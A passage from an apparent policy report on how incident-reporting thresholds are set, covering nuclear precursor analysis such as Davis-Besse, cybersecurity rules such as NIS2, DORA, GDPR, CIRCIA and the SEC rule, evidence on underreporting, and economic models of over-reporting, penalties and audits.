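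As at Reagan National, the right people already had the reports, but no rule required them to act. A precursor analysis would have given them a reason to treat the harmless 1977 event as urgent, because the NRC later rated it far above its cut-off for a significant precursor. Section 50.73 still has a small gap, because it requires licensees to mention earlier similar events only at the same plant. The warning for Three Mile Island came from a different plant, so someone other than the licensee has to connect events across plants.

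### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked tube and corroded the lid, probably over at least four years. The hole was more than six inches deep, and only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

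The reporting clock had not run during those years because nobody had discovered the hole, despite signs of it. Boric acid had built up on the lid, and rust clogged an air monitor's filters so often that workers had to change them every few days. They treated the clogging as a maintenance problem and did not trace the rust to its source. Under NUREG-1022, a technician who sees a problem starts the clock, but that doesn't help much if people see only a symptom and mistake it for something else.

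The NRC also had a warning from inspections at other plants, which had found dangerous cracks in similar tubes. In 2001 its staff prepared an order that would have shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year, but FirstEnergy, the owner, persuaded them to let the plant run until 16 February 2002. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections of the lid, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

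The later analysis estimated the added probability of core damage at 6 × 10⁻³, or about one in 170, for the year before the shutdown. This figure includes the risk from other faults at the plant, such as debris that could have blocked the emergency cooling. The method ranked the event correctly, but only after people had found the hole. To find it sooner, somebody would have had to clean the lid and look underneath.

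### International scales and reports

People outside the nuclear industry usually hear about an event's severity through the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run the scale together. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The ratings depend on harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and the loss of safety layers, so an event can get a rating without any release of radiation. The Davis-Besse hole was rated level 3.

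Governments rate their own events and decide whether to report them to the IAEA. They are expected to report events at level 2 or above, and others that attract international interest, within 24 hours, but reporting is voluntary. A country with few published events may have safe plants or a regulator that is reluctant to report. The scale's manual warns against using it to compare countries.

Severity ratings are also less reliable while a case is still open. Japanese authorities rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 on 12 March 2011, level 5 on 18 March and level 7 on 12 April. The rating rose partly because the accident worsened and partly because information improved. A reporting duty that began at level 5 would not have applied during the first week. The scale also stops at 7, so Chernobyl and Fukushima have the same rating although Chernobyl released several times as much radioactive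 material.

The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency run a separate system for exchanging technical lessons, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. National coordinators send in reports on the causes of events and their remedies. Participants can read these reports, but the public generally can't, which probably makes countries more willing to share details. But each country chooses which events to send, so the system cannot show how often a type of failure happens.

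### Why detailed thresholds are workable here

The NRC oversees fewer than 60 power-plant sites, so its staff can read every written report and question the people who wrote it. A regulator of millions of small users could not apply criteria that require so much engineering judgement.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has inspectors who work at the plants full time. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires licensees to give them office space and immediate access. The inspectors can notice events that a licensee overlooked or decided not to report, although those at Davis-Besse did not uncover the corrosion.

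The plant models are the hardest part to copy, and AI developers have nothing comparable. The models let the NRC compare a clogged strainer with a miswired pump on one scale, and revise its view of an event without relying on the licensee's opinion. But nobody can check a probability of one in a million against experience, so the scores are more trustworthy for ranking events than as exact odds.

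Much of the models' strength comes from routine tests. A plant that starts a diesel generator once a month records 12 attempts a year, whether or not the generator fails. Analysts can calculate a failure rate because they know the number of attempts as well as the number of failures, just as Wald knew how many aircraft had taken off.

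## How do cybersecurity rules decide what must be reported?

The staff of a nuclear plant can find a dead generator by trying to start it. There is no equally simple test for an intruder in a computer network, and the intruder usually tries to hide. Most cybersecurity rules therefore start the reporting clock when the organisation reaches a certain level of knowledge about an incident, but the level required varies considerably between rules.

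The table compares five rules. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is a 2022 US law. Item 1.05 is part of Form 8-K, which companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to tell investors about important events. The other three are EU laws: NIS2 on network security, DORA on the digital resilience of financial firms, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

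| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (as proposed) | Most larger critical-infrastructure organisations, and some smaller ones | Substantial incidents that actually jeopardise systems or data; ransom payments | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from payment |
| SEC item 1.05 | Public companies | Incidents that are material to investors | Four business days from a finding of materiality |
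| NIS2 Article 23 | Organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services | Incidents that caused, or could cause, serious disruption, loss or damage | From awareness: warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
| DORA | Financial firms | Incidents that affect critical services and pass further tests | Four hours from classification as major, normally within 24 hours of awareness |
| GDPR Article 33 | Organisations that control personal data | Any personal data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness |

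Suppose an intruder enters a company's network on 2 March 2026, staff confirm a theft of customer data on 18 May, and executives decide on Monday 1 June that the theft is material. If all five rules applied, the DORA notice and the NIS2 warning would be due by 19 May, the CIRCIA and GDPR reports by 21 May, and the SEC filing by 5 June. None of these deadlines limits how long an intrusion can go undetected, which in this example is 77 days.

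### Belief and materiality

Congress left the details of CIRCIA to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA missed another target in September, sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and that the rule was still under review on 11 November. The rule's contents were not public, so the only detailed terms available were those CISA proposed in April 2024.

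To be reportable under the proposed CIRCIA rule, an incident must "actually jeopardize" information or a system. The word "actually" excludes attacks that the organisation's defences blocked. The incident must also be substantial, for example because it seriously affects safety, disrupts operations or involves a significant compromise of a third party. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes the proposed rule as if it were final.

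An organisation can reasonably believe that an incident has occurred well before it understands the cause, so open cases would enter the record early and the organisation would add to its report later. The duty to report ransom payments has an even more reliable trigger, because an organisation will almost always know that it has paid. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) notes that this duty covers payments even when the attack itself would not qualify for reporting.

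Under the SEC's rule, in force since December 2023, a company must report an incident if it concludes that the incident is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovery, but the rule sets no number of days. A breach that would be material to a small company may not be material to a large one, even if it harmed the same number of people. That is sensible for investors, but it makes these filings a poor measure of the harm intrusions cause.

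### Europe's figures in euros and hours

NIS2 calls an incident significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. "Severe" and "considerable" leave much to judgement, so the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) adds more specific tests for digital businesses such as cloud providers, online marketplaces and social networks. *Article 3 Significant incidents* (2024), Springlex's copy of the legal text, sets the financial threshold at a direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. The threshold is therefore €200,000 for a company with a turnover of €4 million, and €500,000 for any company with a turnover of €10 million or more. A cloud service that is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes also counts, regardless of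 the financial loss.

Under DORA, an incident is major if it affects critical services and also involves either malicious access that could lead to data loss or at least two other effects above set limits. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these limits: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more EU countries, and a cost above €100,000. Suppose a faulty update disrupts a critical payment service for 30 hours, affects 4% of a small bank's clients in one country and costs €80,000. If duration is the only limit the incident exceeds, the bank does not have to report it. If the cost were €120,000, the bank would have to report it because it would exceed two limits. Requiring two effects screens out long but trivial faults, but it also misses some incidents that are very bad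 in only one respect.

The NIS2 regulation also treats incidents that are too small individually as one significant incident if they share an apparent root cause, occur at least twice within six months and together pass the financial limit (Springlex, 2024). Three outages within six months that each cost €200,000 would qualify if the same software fault caused them. DORA has a similar rule. The FAA reviewers had no such rule when they assessed 874 encounters near Reagan National one at a time.

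Someone still has to recognise the common cause, so unexplained incidents are hard to count together. The rules also combine incidents only within one organisation. In 2023 attackers compromised more than 20 Danish energy companies through a flaw in the same firewall product. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti, 2025) describes how SektorCERT, a non-profit security team formed by the sector's companies, investigated the attacks together. A single company would have seen only its own part. The reporting form that CISA introduced in November 2026 should help analysts link such incidents, since organisations use it to describe attackers' methods in standard terms that can be compared.

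### "Capable of causing"

The words "capable of causing" in NIS2 extend the reporting duty to events that did no harm. If an intruder gains control of a cloud provider's billing system and staff remove him within an hour, the provider may lose nothing, but it must still report the incident if the access could have cost it more than €500,000. If only actual losses counted, a provider could avoid reporting through luck, which would repeat the mistake people make when they treat a near miss as a success.

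The wording applies only after an incident, which NIS2 defines as an event that compromises data or services. If the provider's staff had blocked the intruder at the login page, nothing would have been compromised and the provider would not have had to report it, however much he could have stolen. NIS2 calls such an event a near miss. The usual definition of a near miss also covers some events that NIS2 classes as incidents and requires providers to report.

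Potential loss is harder to establish than actual loss, and the organisation makes the estimate itself. Two honest engineers could disagree about whether an intruder in the billing system would have reached the payment accounts. An organisation that wants to avoid reporting can choose the lower estimate, and a regulator will find that hard to disprove unless the logs survive.

Springlex's *Article 30 Voluntary notification of relevant information* (2022) allows organisations to report near misses, threats and lesser incidents voluntarily, and allows authorities to deal with compulsory notices first. Notices of significant cyber threats are also voluntary under DORA, according to the title of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024).

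In 2020 the Commission proposed a stricter rule that would have required organisations to report any significant threat they identified that could have led to a significant incident. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed this duty from its version in 2021, saying it had streamlined reporting to avoid over-reporting and an excessive burden.

### Noise and burden

Opponents of broad thresholds argue that an authority that receives too many trivial reports will overlook important ones, and that writing reports takes staff away from repairing systems. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) records complaints that the proposed CIRCIA definition would flood the agency with low-impact reports. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE, in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), objects more to inconsistent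 timing, which it says forces companies to file premature updates.

CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations and produce roughly 210,000 reports over the 11 years of its cost analysis. That is fewer than one report per organisation, which suggests that the volume would be manageable. The forecast could be wrong, and covering only the most important organisations would reduce the total cost. But the figures suggest that the burden would come largely from preparing for an incident and working out whether it must be reported, and a higher severity threshold would do little to reduce that work.

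Companies that report more than they must can also add noise. In May 2024 a senior SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked companies to stop using item 1.05 for incidents they had not found material and to report them under a different item. He was concerned that investors would otherwise struggle to tell which incidents mattered. Separating the two kinds of report preserves the extra information, and a regulator could separate near misses in the same way.

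Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre received about 63,000 voluntary reports in 2024, before reporting became compulsory for critical infrastructure. Most came from the public, and many concerned attempted fraud. The compulsory scheme that began in April 2025 brought in only about 160 reports in its first six months. A large number of voluntary reports can therefore contain very little about near misses at power stations or hospitals. In the EU, national authorities send summaries of all notices, including near misses, to the cybersecurity agency ENISA. According to Springlex (2022), NIS2 requires ENISA to share its findings with two official networks every six months, but not with the public.

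### Europe's plan for fewer breach notices

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus* explains that organisations would have to report a personal data breach to the regulator only if it was likely to create a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*, they could also send notices under the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and two other laws through a single EU portal run by ENISA.

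In *Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued that the portal would only add complexity to systems that countries already run. On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed a negotiating position that would replace the portal with one entry point in each country, supported by an EU information point. The position keeps the high-risk threshold and the 96-hour deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026).

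None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has adopted its own position (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, 2026). In March, EU leaders wanted all such packages agreed before the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026), but by November the target had moved to the end of 2027.

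The higher threshold would affect the record more than the extra day. At present, an organisation that is unsure about the risk should report, because the exception covers only breaches that are unlikely to pose one. Under the new wording, it could often choose not to report, so the number of notices would fall even if the number of breaches did not.

Article 33 offers a partial remedy because it already requires organisations to document every personal data breach, including those they do not report, so that the regulator can check their decisions. If the final law keeps this duty, regulators could inspect a random sample of the files and estimate how many breaches fell below the new threshold. Sampling would cost far less than receiving a notice of every breach.

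### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes the most widely quoted figures on detection lag, which the industry calls dwell time. *M-Trends 2025* reports a median of 11 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024. In 57% of cases the victim first learned of the intrusion from a third party, such as the police, or from the attackers. The median was 10 days when the victim's own staff discovered the intrusion, 26 when a third party did, and 5 when the attackers announced it, usually with a ransom note.

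IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches gives a far longer time, an average of 181 days to identify a breach. Both figures can be right, because a few very long intrusions raise an average much more than a median, and because IBM studied organisations that had lost data, whereas Mandiant's cases include many kinds of attack.

Both samples include only intrusions that somebody eventually found, and Mandiant's includes only those that also seemed serious enough to justify hiring investigators. Suppose that of 100 intrusions, 40 are ransomware attacks that become obvious after five days and 60 are spying operations, of which 30 are found after 300 days and 30 are never found. The median time to discovery is five days for the 70 recorded cases but 300 days for all 100 intrusions.

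Spying operations can last far longer than that. In February 2024, CISA and its partners warned that a Chinese state-sponsored group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some US critical-infrastructure networks for at least five years. An intrusion that began then and is still running would not affect either company's figures.

The trend has a similar problem. Mandiant's median for 2011 was 416 days, and outsiders had discovered 94% of those cases. Detection has very probably improved since then, but ransomware has also become much more common, which would have reduced the median even if no organisation had become better at finding spies.

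### When not looking means not reporting

If a rule starts the reporting deadline when an incident is discovered, organisations that detect fewer incidents have fewer to report. Suppose two companies each suffer 20 reportable intrusions a year. One detects 80% and files 16 reports, while the other detects 20% and files four. The second company has lower legal costs and less bad publicity, and it looks four times safer to anyone who counts the reports. Buying monitoring as good as the first company's would quadruple its reports, which gives it an incentive not to improve detection.

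Whether an organisation detects an intrusion can depend on how much it spends. In 2023, attackers whom US officials linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read mail at 22 organisations. The US State Department discovered the intrusion in June because it paid for a licence with more detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access. Customers with cheaper licences did not get those logs, so they could not have found the intrusion this way. Microsoft later gave more customers the logs at no extra charge.

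Sometimes the organisation that must report an incident does not hold the evidence. A company that rents its software, for example, may need its supplier's logs to learn of a break-in, and the supplier may have a different reporting duty or none. Gomez and colleagues found, when they tested reporting criteria, that a threshold cannot work if it depends on data that nobody has.

Organisations can gain more from delay under some knowledge triggers than others. Under a materiality trigger, a company can delay reporting by being slow to detect an incident and slow to assess it. DORA limits delay in assessment by normally requiring notice within 24 hours of awareness, although a firm that recognises an incident as major after that deadline has four hours from that point. Under the GDPR, EU regulators treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that personal data have been compromised,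 and they expect it to investigate the first signs promptly.

A reporting deadline can also run from when the organisation should have known about a breach. US health-privacy law treats a breach as discovered on the first day that reasonable diligence would have revealed it. The Irish data protection regulator applied a similar idea to Twitter, which had accidentally made some private tweets public. Staff at the US parent company recognised a possible data breach on 3 January 2019 but did not promptly tell the Irish subsidiary, which had the duty to report. The subsidiary notified the regulator on 8 January. The regulator held that the subsidiary ought to have known by 3 January and fined it €450,000.

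Such a standard still works only if someone eventually discovers the event. Minimum requirements for monitoring and keeping logs address the problem more directly because a regulator can check compliance before anything goes wrong. NIS2 and its regulation include such requirements, which resemble the compulsory equipment tests at nuclear plants. They cannot guarantee detection, but they make it harder for an organization to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

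### Incidents that organisations knew about and kept quiet

The best direct measurement of underreporting comes from the FBI's infiltration of Hive, a ransomware gang. The FBI secretly gained access to Hive's servers in July 2022 and for seven months could see whom it attacked. Only about 20% of the victims had reported to law enforcement. Hive had demanded money from them, so undetected attacks don't explain the low reporting rate. Many victims had no legal duty to tell the police, and the figure covers only one gang, but few studies have such a good list of incidents that doesn't depend on victims' reports.

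Public companies may be most reluctant to disclose the worst attacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that US companies disclosed themselves with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was revealed, compared with 0.7% for disclosed attacks. They concluded that managers tended to withhold the more severe attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment, which would make the difference in severity look larger than it was, and the study could not include attacks that were never revealed. If managers do withhold the more severe attacks, correcting disclosure records on the assumption that severe attacks are more likely to appear in them would increase the error.

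Surveys suggest that pressure to stay silent is common. In a 2025 survey of about 1,200 security professionals by the security company Bitdefender, 58% said someone had told them to keep a breach confidential when they thought it should be reported. This is weaker evidence than the Hive figure because respondents may have been wrong about the law and Bitdefender sells products to the people it surveyed.

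Yahoo's case shows how a company can conceal a breach without anyone deciding to break a rule. Its security team learned in December 2014 that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts, but Yahoo did not disclose the theft until September 2016. The SEC found that senior managers and lawyers had failed to investigate properly whether investors needed to know, and Yahoo's successor company paid a $35 million penalty in 2018. The current rule, which requires companies to make that decision without unreasonable delay, would apply to such a case, but the SEC would have to learn of the breach before it could examine how long the decision took.

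Reporting habits vary widely even under one law. The law firm DLA Piper counted about 33,500 GDPR breach notices in the Netherlands in the year to January 2025 and about 27,800 in Germany, which has more than four times as many people. The Dutch rate per person was therefore over five times the German rate. Most of that gap probably reflects how organisations interpret the duty and what their regulators have taught them to expect, rather than a difference in how often breaches occur.

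## Where should the line be drawn when many events are missing?

Any reporting threshold trades the value of early warnings against the cost of handling reports. Suppose that an event of some class signals a serious hazard with probability *q*. If it does, early notice is worth *B*, because somebody can fix the hazard before it causes more damage. Filing and reading the report cost *c* in total, whether or not there is a hazard. The average report is then worth *qB*, so an authority should require one when *qB* is greater than *c*, or

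*q* > *c*/*B*

The NRC's cut-offs for nuclear precursors are also thresholds on a probability, which the NRC gets from plant models. Most regulators have no such models and have to estimate *q* from past records, which are missing many events.

### A worked example

The invented record from earlier held 45 near misses and 9 serious harms, while the true numbers were 900 and 10. A crude estimate of *q* for a near miss is the number of serious harms divided by the number of near misses. This assumes that exactly one near miss would have revealed the hazard behind each serious harm, though real hazards may produce many near misses or none. The estimate is 20% from the record (9 ÷ 45) and 1.1% from the true numbers (10 ÷ 900).

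Suppose early notice of a serious hazard is worth $10 million and a report costs $200,000, which might cover a full investigation. The line *c*/*B* is then 2%. A regulator who trusted the raw record would require a separate report of every near miss. On the corrected figures, each report would be worth about $111,000 on average, less than it costs, so companies should log near misses and report them only as totals. If a report costs $20,000, the line falls to 0.2%, and both the raw and corrected estimates favour individual reports. The bias changes the decision only when the line lies between the two estimates.

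Serious harms are 18 times as likely as near misses to be recorded here, so the record exaggerates *q* by a factor of 18. A regulator doesn't need to know this ratio exactly. When *q* is 20% in the record and the line is at 2%, the decision changes only if serious harms are more than ten times as likely as near misses to be recorded. With a line at 0.2%, they would have to be more than 100 times as likely.

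The corrected figure is an average over all 900 near misses, including 855 that were never recorded. If staff mostly record the alarming ones, the near misses they would report under a rule may be more informative than the average. Following up a sample of those reports would show how many pointed to a real hazard.

### When the serious events are the silent ones

The error is in the opposite direction if a system logs every minor event automatically but people rarely discover the serious failures. Suppose software logs all 400 cases in which an automated system briefly exceeded its permissions. The same weakness also caused 20 serious failures, each with a 5% chance of discovery, so the record contains one of them on average. The apparent *q* is 1 in 400, or 0.25%, but the true *q* is 20 in 400, or 5%. With the line at 2%, a regulator who relied on the record would not require reports of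 these events, although they are well worth reporting.

Correcting only for missing near misses would therefore be a mistake, because it always lowers the estimate of *q* and makes a higher threshold look justified. The regulator also needs evidence about serious failures that nobody has found.

The value of early notice, *B*, is uncertain too and depends on what the recipient does. Reports of close passes near Reagan National had little value while no one had to act on them. The tenth report of a known flaw is usually worth less than the first, unless the repetition shows that a repair has failed.

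### Too many reports

The rule above treats each report separately, but an authority's staff must divide their attention among all of them. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models the consequences for banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the government. In the model, a bank that monitors a transaction gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank either files a report or does not, and cannot convey how suspicious the transaction looks. The government then decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank for any laundering that it prosecutes and the bank did not report, but does not penalize the bank for reporting an innocent customer.

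If fines are very low, a bank saves money by not monitoring transactions at all. Moderate fines can make it monitor them and report only the suspicious ones. If fines exceed a certain level, the bank reports everything to be safe, and the government can no longer tell which transactions the bank thought suspicious.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 80% of the time. Reporting only suspicious transactions produces 260 reports, of which 80 (31%) concern laundering. Reporting everything produces 1,000 reports, of which 100 (10%) do. In the model, the government investigates a transaction in proportion to the chance that it is laundering. If its probability of uncovering the truth equals that chance, it catches about 25 of the 100 launderers in the first case but only 10 in the second, the same number it would catch without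 any reports.

Takáts recommends lower fines, a fee for each report, or a period in which banks that report well are safe from fines. Takáts also finds, counterintuitively, that the fine should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. More harm justifies more government investigation, which is more likely to uncover something the bank left out, so a smaller fine gives the bank the same incentive.

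Lower filing costs make excessive reporting more likely in this model. This can be consistent with the *c*/*B* rule, where a lower *c* justifies more reports, because *c* includes the cost of reading reports as well as filing them. Software that drafts reports at almost no cost lowers the sender's share of *c*, but the authority's staff may then have more to read. Thomson Reuters, which sells compliance software, has published a prediction that AI agents will cause a surge in banks' reports and add noise.

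Two of the model's assumptions fit incident reporting poorly. An incident report can state the type and severity of the event, so the authority can sort reports before reading them closely. Banks report on their customers, whereas an organisation that reports an incident usually exposes its own failure. It already has reasons to keep quiet, and charging it a fee would add another. The risk of crying wolf is therefore a reason to label and sort reports, but a weaker reason to discourage them.

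### Did more reports make banks' warnings less useful?

Takáts offers US data that fit the theory. Reports from deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Fines also rose, while prosecutions for money laundering fell from a peak in 1999. This evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody can measure laundering precisely and prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

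Studies of Italian banks reach different conclusions. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, examine 2009–2012, just after Italy began asking banks to judge risks themselves instead of applying standard criteria. They conclude that false alarms probably increased and that banks missed fewer real cases, though they infer the drop in missed cases from their model rather than observe it. If they are right, over-reporting had a benefit as well as a drawback. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after inspections, using other banks to account for general trends. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones.

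US authorities now receive far more reports than in Takáts's period. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the US Treasury unit that collects them, counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022. Criminal investigators at the US tax authority searched the unit's data in 94% of their cases, but only 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with a filing. Most of the value to these investigators may therefore come from searching old reports once they have a suspect. The crying-wolf model doesn't account for reports that nobody reads on arrival but that become useful later.

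These figures come from an agency with an interest in showing that its data are useful, and they don't show how many of the 4.8 million reports helped anyone. The Treasury thinks too many of the reports are poor. FinCEN (2025) announced guidance to reduce low-value work, and a senior official said that reports should not be "overwhelming the system with noise".

### Penalties and leniency

The *c*/*B* rule also assumes that organisations report everything it covers. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how lower penalties for people who report themselves can bring reporting closer to complete. The paper starts from the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which the authority catches only some of those who cause harm.

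Suppose a company has a 20% chance of getting caught and would then pay a $5 million fine, so its expected fine is $1 million. If it can report itself and pay slightly less than $1 million, reporting is cheaper on average. The company still expects to pay about as much for causing harm, so deterrence barely changes. The authority saves the expense of finding the company, and the company benefits from a certain penalty if it dislikes risk.

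This reasoning applies only when the company knows what happened, so a discount can't produce reports of silent failures. It also assumes that the penalty is the only deterrent to reporting. The Dutch plant operators already had a guarantee against punishment, and the main obstacle to reporting was that they did not see their recoveries as reportable.

A full waiver, like the one for US pilots, is more generous than this reasoning supports, because the person who reports faces no penalty for the violation. It seems justified for inadvertent errors, where a fine would deter little and the information is valuable. It would be harder to defend for a company that knowingly skipped a safety test to save money, since a prompt report would let it escape the penalty for that choice.

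### Reporting duties without audits

Publicity and paperwork can cost more than any fine. If reporting costs the company in the last example $3 million in lost business and administration, even waiving the whole fine won't make reporting cheaper than staying silent. A silent company has a 20% chance of paying both the $5 million fine and the $3 million, for an expected cost of $1.6 million.

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, turn this comparison into a general condition. Let disclosure cost a firm *D*, let the penalty for an unreported breach be *S*, and let *a* be the probability of an audit, which they assume always finds the breach. Reporting costs *D*, and silence costs *a*(*D* + *S*) on average, so the firm reports only if

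*a* ≥ *D* ÷ (*D* + *S*)

The company above would need to face at least a 37.5% probability of being audited. If the penalty equals the cost of disclosure, the required probability is 50%. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so Laube and Böhme calculate that it would have needed more than 40,000 audits per period at that probability. A penalty nine times the cost of disclosure would reduce the required probability to 10% and the number of audits to 8,000.

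A higher penalty also falls on firms that never knew about their breach, because an audit in this model can't distinguish them from firms that hid one. Laube and Böhme find that compulsory reporting reduces total costs to society only if disclosure costs are low, firms are good at detecting breaches, and a breach at one firm puts others at considerable risk. The authority must also turn reports into advice that helps other firms, and Laube and Böhme found no empirical evidence on how well authorities do this.

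The model has only two identical firms, and only audits can reveal an unreported breach. In reality, victims, employees and journalists also reveal breaches, which has the same effect as raising *a*. Some firms also report without audits, for reasons outside the model. About a fifth of Hive's ransomware victims told law enforcement, although many had no duty to. But that low share and the Italian evidence on inspections both suggest that a legal duty to report is weak without audits.

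### Why looking harder must not be punished

A stricter threshold can reduce the number of events that anyone knows about. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a monitor that finds 50 near misses nobody would otherwise notice. Finding each one early saves the company $30,000, or $1.5 million in total, so the monitor pays for itself. A new rule then makes every near miss reportable, and each report costs the company $15,000. Each near miss found now saves only $15,000, or $750,000 in total, which is less than the monitor costs. A company that cared only about money would switch the monitor off, and the authority would receive none of the 50 reports even though no one had broken the reporting rule.

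Companies also monitor for other reasons, including concern for safety, so few would respond this mechanically. But the incentive is strongest where the harm falls on outsiders, because finding the problem then saves the company little.

Random audits can restore the incentive to monitor. If an audit has a 10% chance of finding each event that the company missed, a penalty of $35,000 per event would make the monitor worth its cost again. Missing an event would then cost the company $30,000 in avoidable losses plus $5,000 in expected penalties and reporting costs, while finding and reporting it would cost $15,000. The difference is $20,000 per event, or $1 million for all 50.

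Too much pressure to detect incidents is also harmful. Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* models spending on detection and prevention separately. In the model, the regulator audits every firm and penalises unreported breaches, including those the firm did not detect. Firms then spend more on detection and less on prevention than would be best for society. Auditing every firm is an extreme case, but the result is a good reason not to set penalties for missed events as high as possible.

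A duty to monitor, like the one in NIS2, is more direct. The authority can specify which activity an organisation must log, how long it must keep the logs and how often someone must search them. The authority can also plant test events to check whether the monitoring detects them, since an organisation could meet the written standard with a monitor that finds very little.

Monitoring records would also help auditors distinguish concealment from ignorance. If a log shows that an alert reached an employee who closed it without a report, the organisation knew or should have known. If the organisation met the monitoring standard and still missed the event, there is little reason to punish it. Regulators could then reserve heavier penalties for organisations that concealed an event or failed to monitor for it.

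A fine that grows with the detection lag encourages early searches, but it also punishes a company that searches its old logs and reports what it finds, which gives companies a reason not to search them. The penalty should therefore apply when an auditor or victim finds the event first, but not when the company finds its own old event and reports it promptly. The company could still be liable for the harm itself.

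### Immediate reports, totals and samples

No single threshold suits all these purposes, because some forms of reporting are more burdensome than others. Immediate notice of an individual event is a lot of work for both sides and makes sense only where *q* is high or delay would do serious harm. The events that require it should be few and easy to recognise. They should include some conditions that have not yet done harm, such as the failure of a main safeguard, because a list limited to harms would leave out warning signs.

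For more common events, periodic totals are much cheaper. Suppose the company with 900 near misses can compile quarterly figures by type and cause for $50,000 each, or $200,000 a year. That is the cost of one full report in the first version of the example. By the same *c*/*B* rule, the totals are worth having if they give at least a 2% chance each year of exposing one $10 million hazard early. They should state how much activity the organisation monitored, because a rise in near misses means little if monitoring doubled. They also need a level at which somebody must investigate, or a cluster may go unexamined, as at Reagan National.

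Totals still depend on what organisations notice and how they classify it, so an independent reviewer should check random samples of logged near misses and raw activity logs. Counting how many of the sampled near misses point to a serious hazard gives a direct estimate of *q*. The activity logs should include periods in which nobody reported anything, so that the reviewer can count the events the organisation missed and estimate the recording probability.

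A small sample may not be enough to decide where the line belongs. If a reviewer examines 150 random near misses and finds no serious hazard, the upper limit for *q* is about 2%, just low enough to justify leaving near misses below a 2% line. But if the true rate is 1.1%, the reviewer will probably find one or two serious hazards. Finding two gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 5%, which includes the line. The authority would then have to combine samples from several organisations or years, and keep its current rule in the meantime.

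### Revising the line

The first threshold will probably be wrong, because the authority must set it before having good estimates of *q*. In the worked example, suppose an audit shows that the record captures 15% of near misses, not 5%. The 45 entries then represent 300 near misses instead of 900, and *q* becomes 10 in 300, or 3.3%. That is above the 2% line, so near misses would need individual reports instead of totals.

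Authorities often leave thresholds unchanged for too long. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a figure that dates from 1970, although prices have risen roughly eightfold since. FinCEN received 21.5 million of these reports in fiscal year 2025. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML reporting cutoffs*, reports that in July 2026 members of both parties were still asking the agency to raise the figure. A fixed review date would make such neglect less likely.

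Revising the line is risky because organisations that dislike reporting will use each review to argue for a higher one. The authority could limit this by stating in advance what evidence would move the line in each direction. A fall in reports should not be enough, because less monitoring could cause it. When the authority stops requiring individual reports of a class of event, it should continue to sample that class so that it can find out if the change was a mistake.

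### The case for one high threshold

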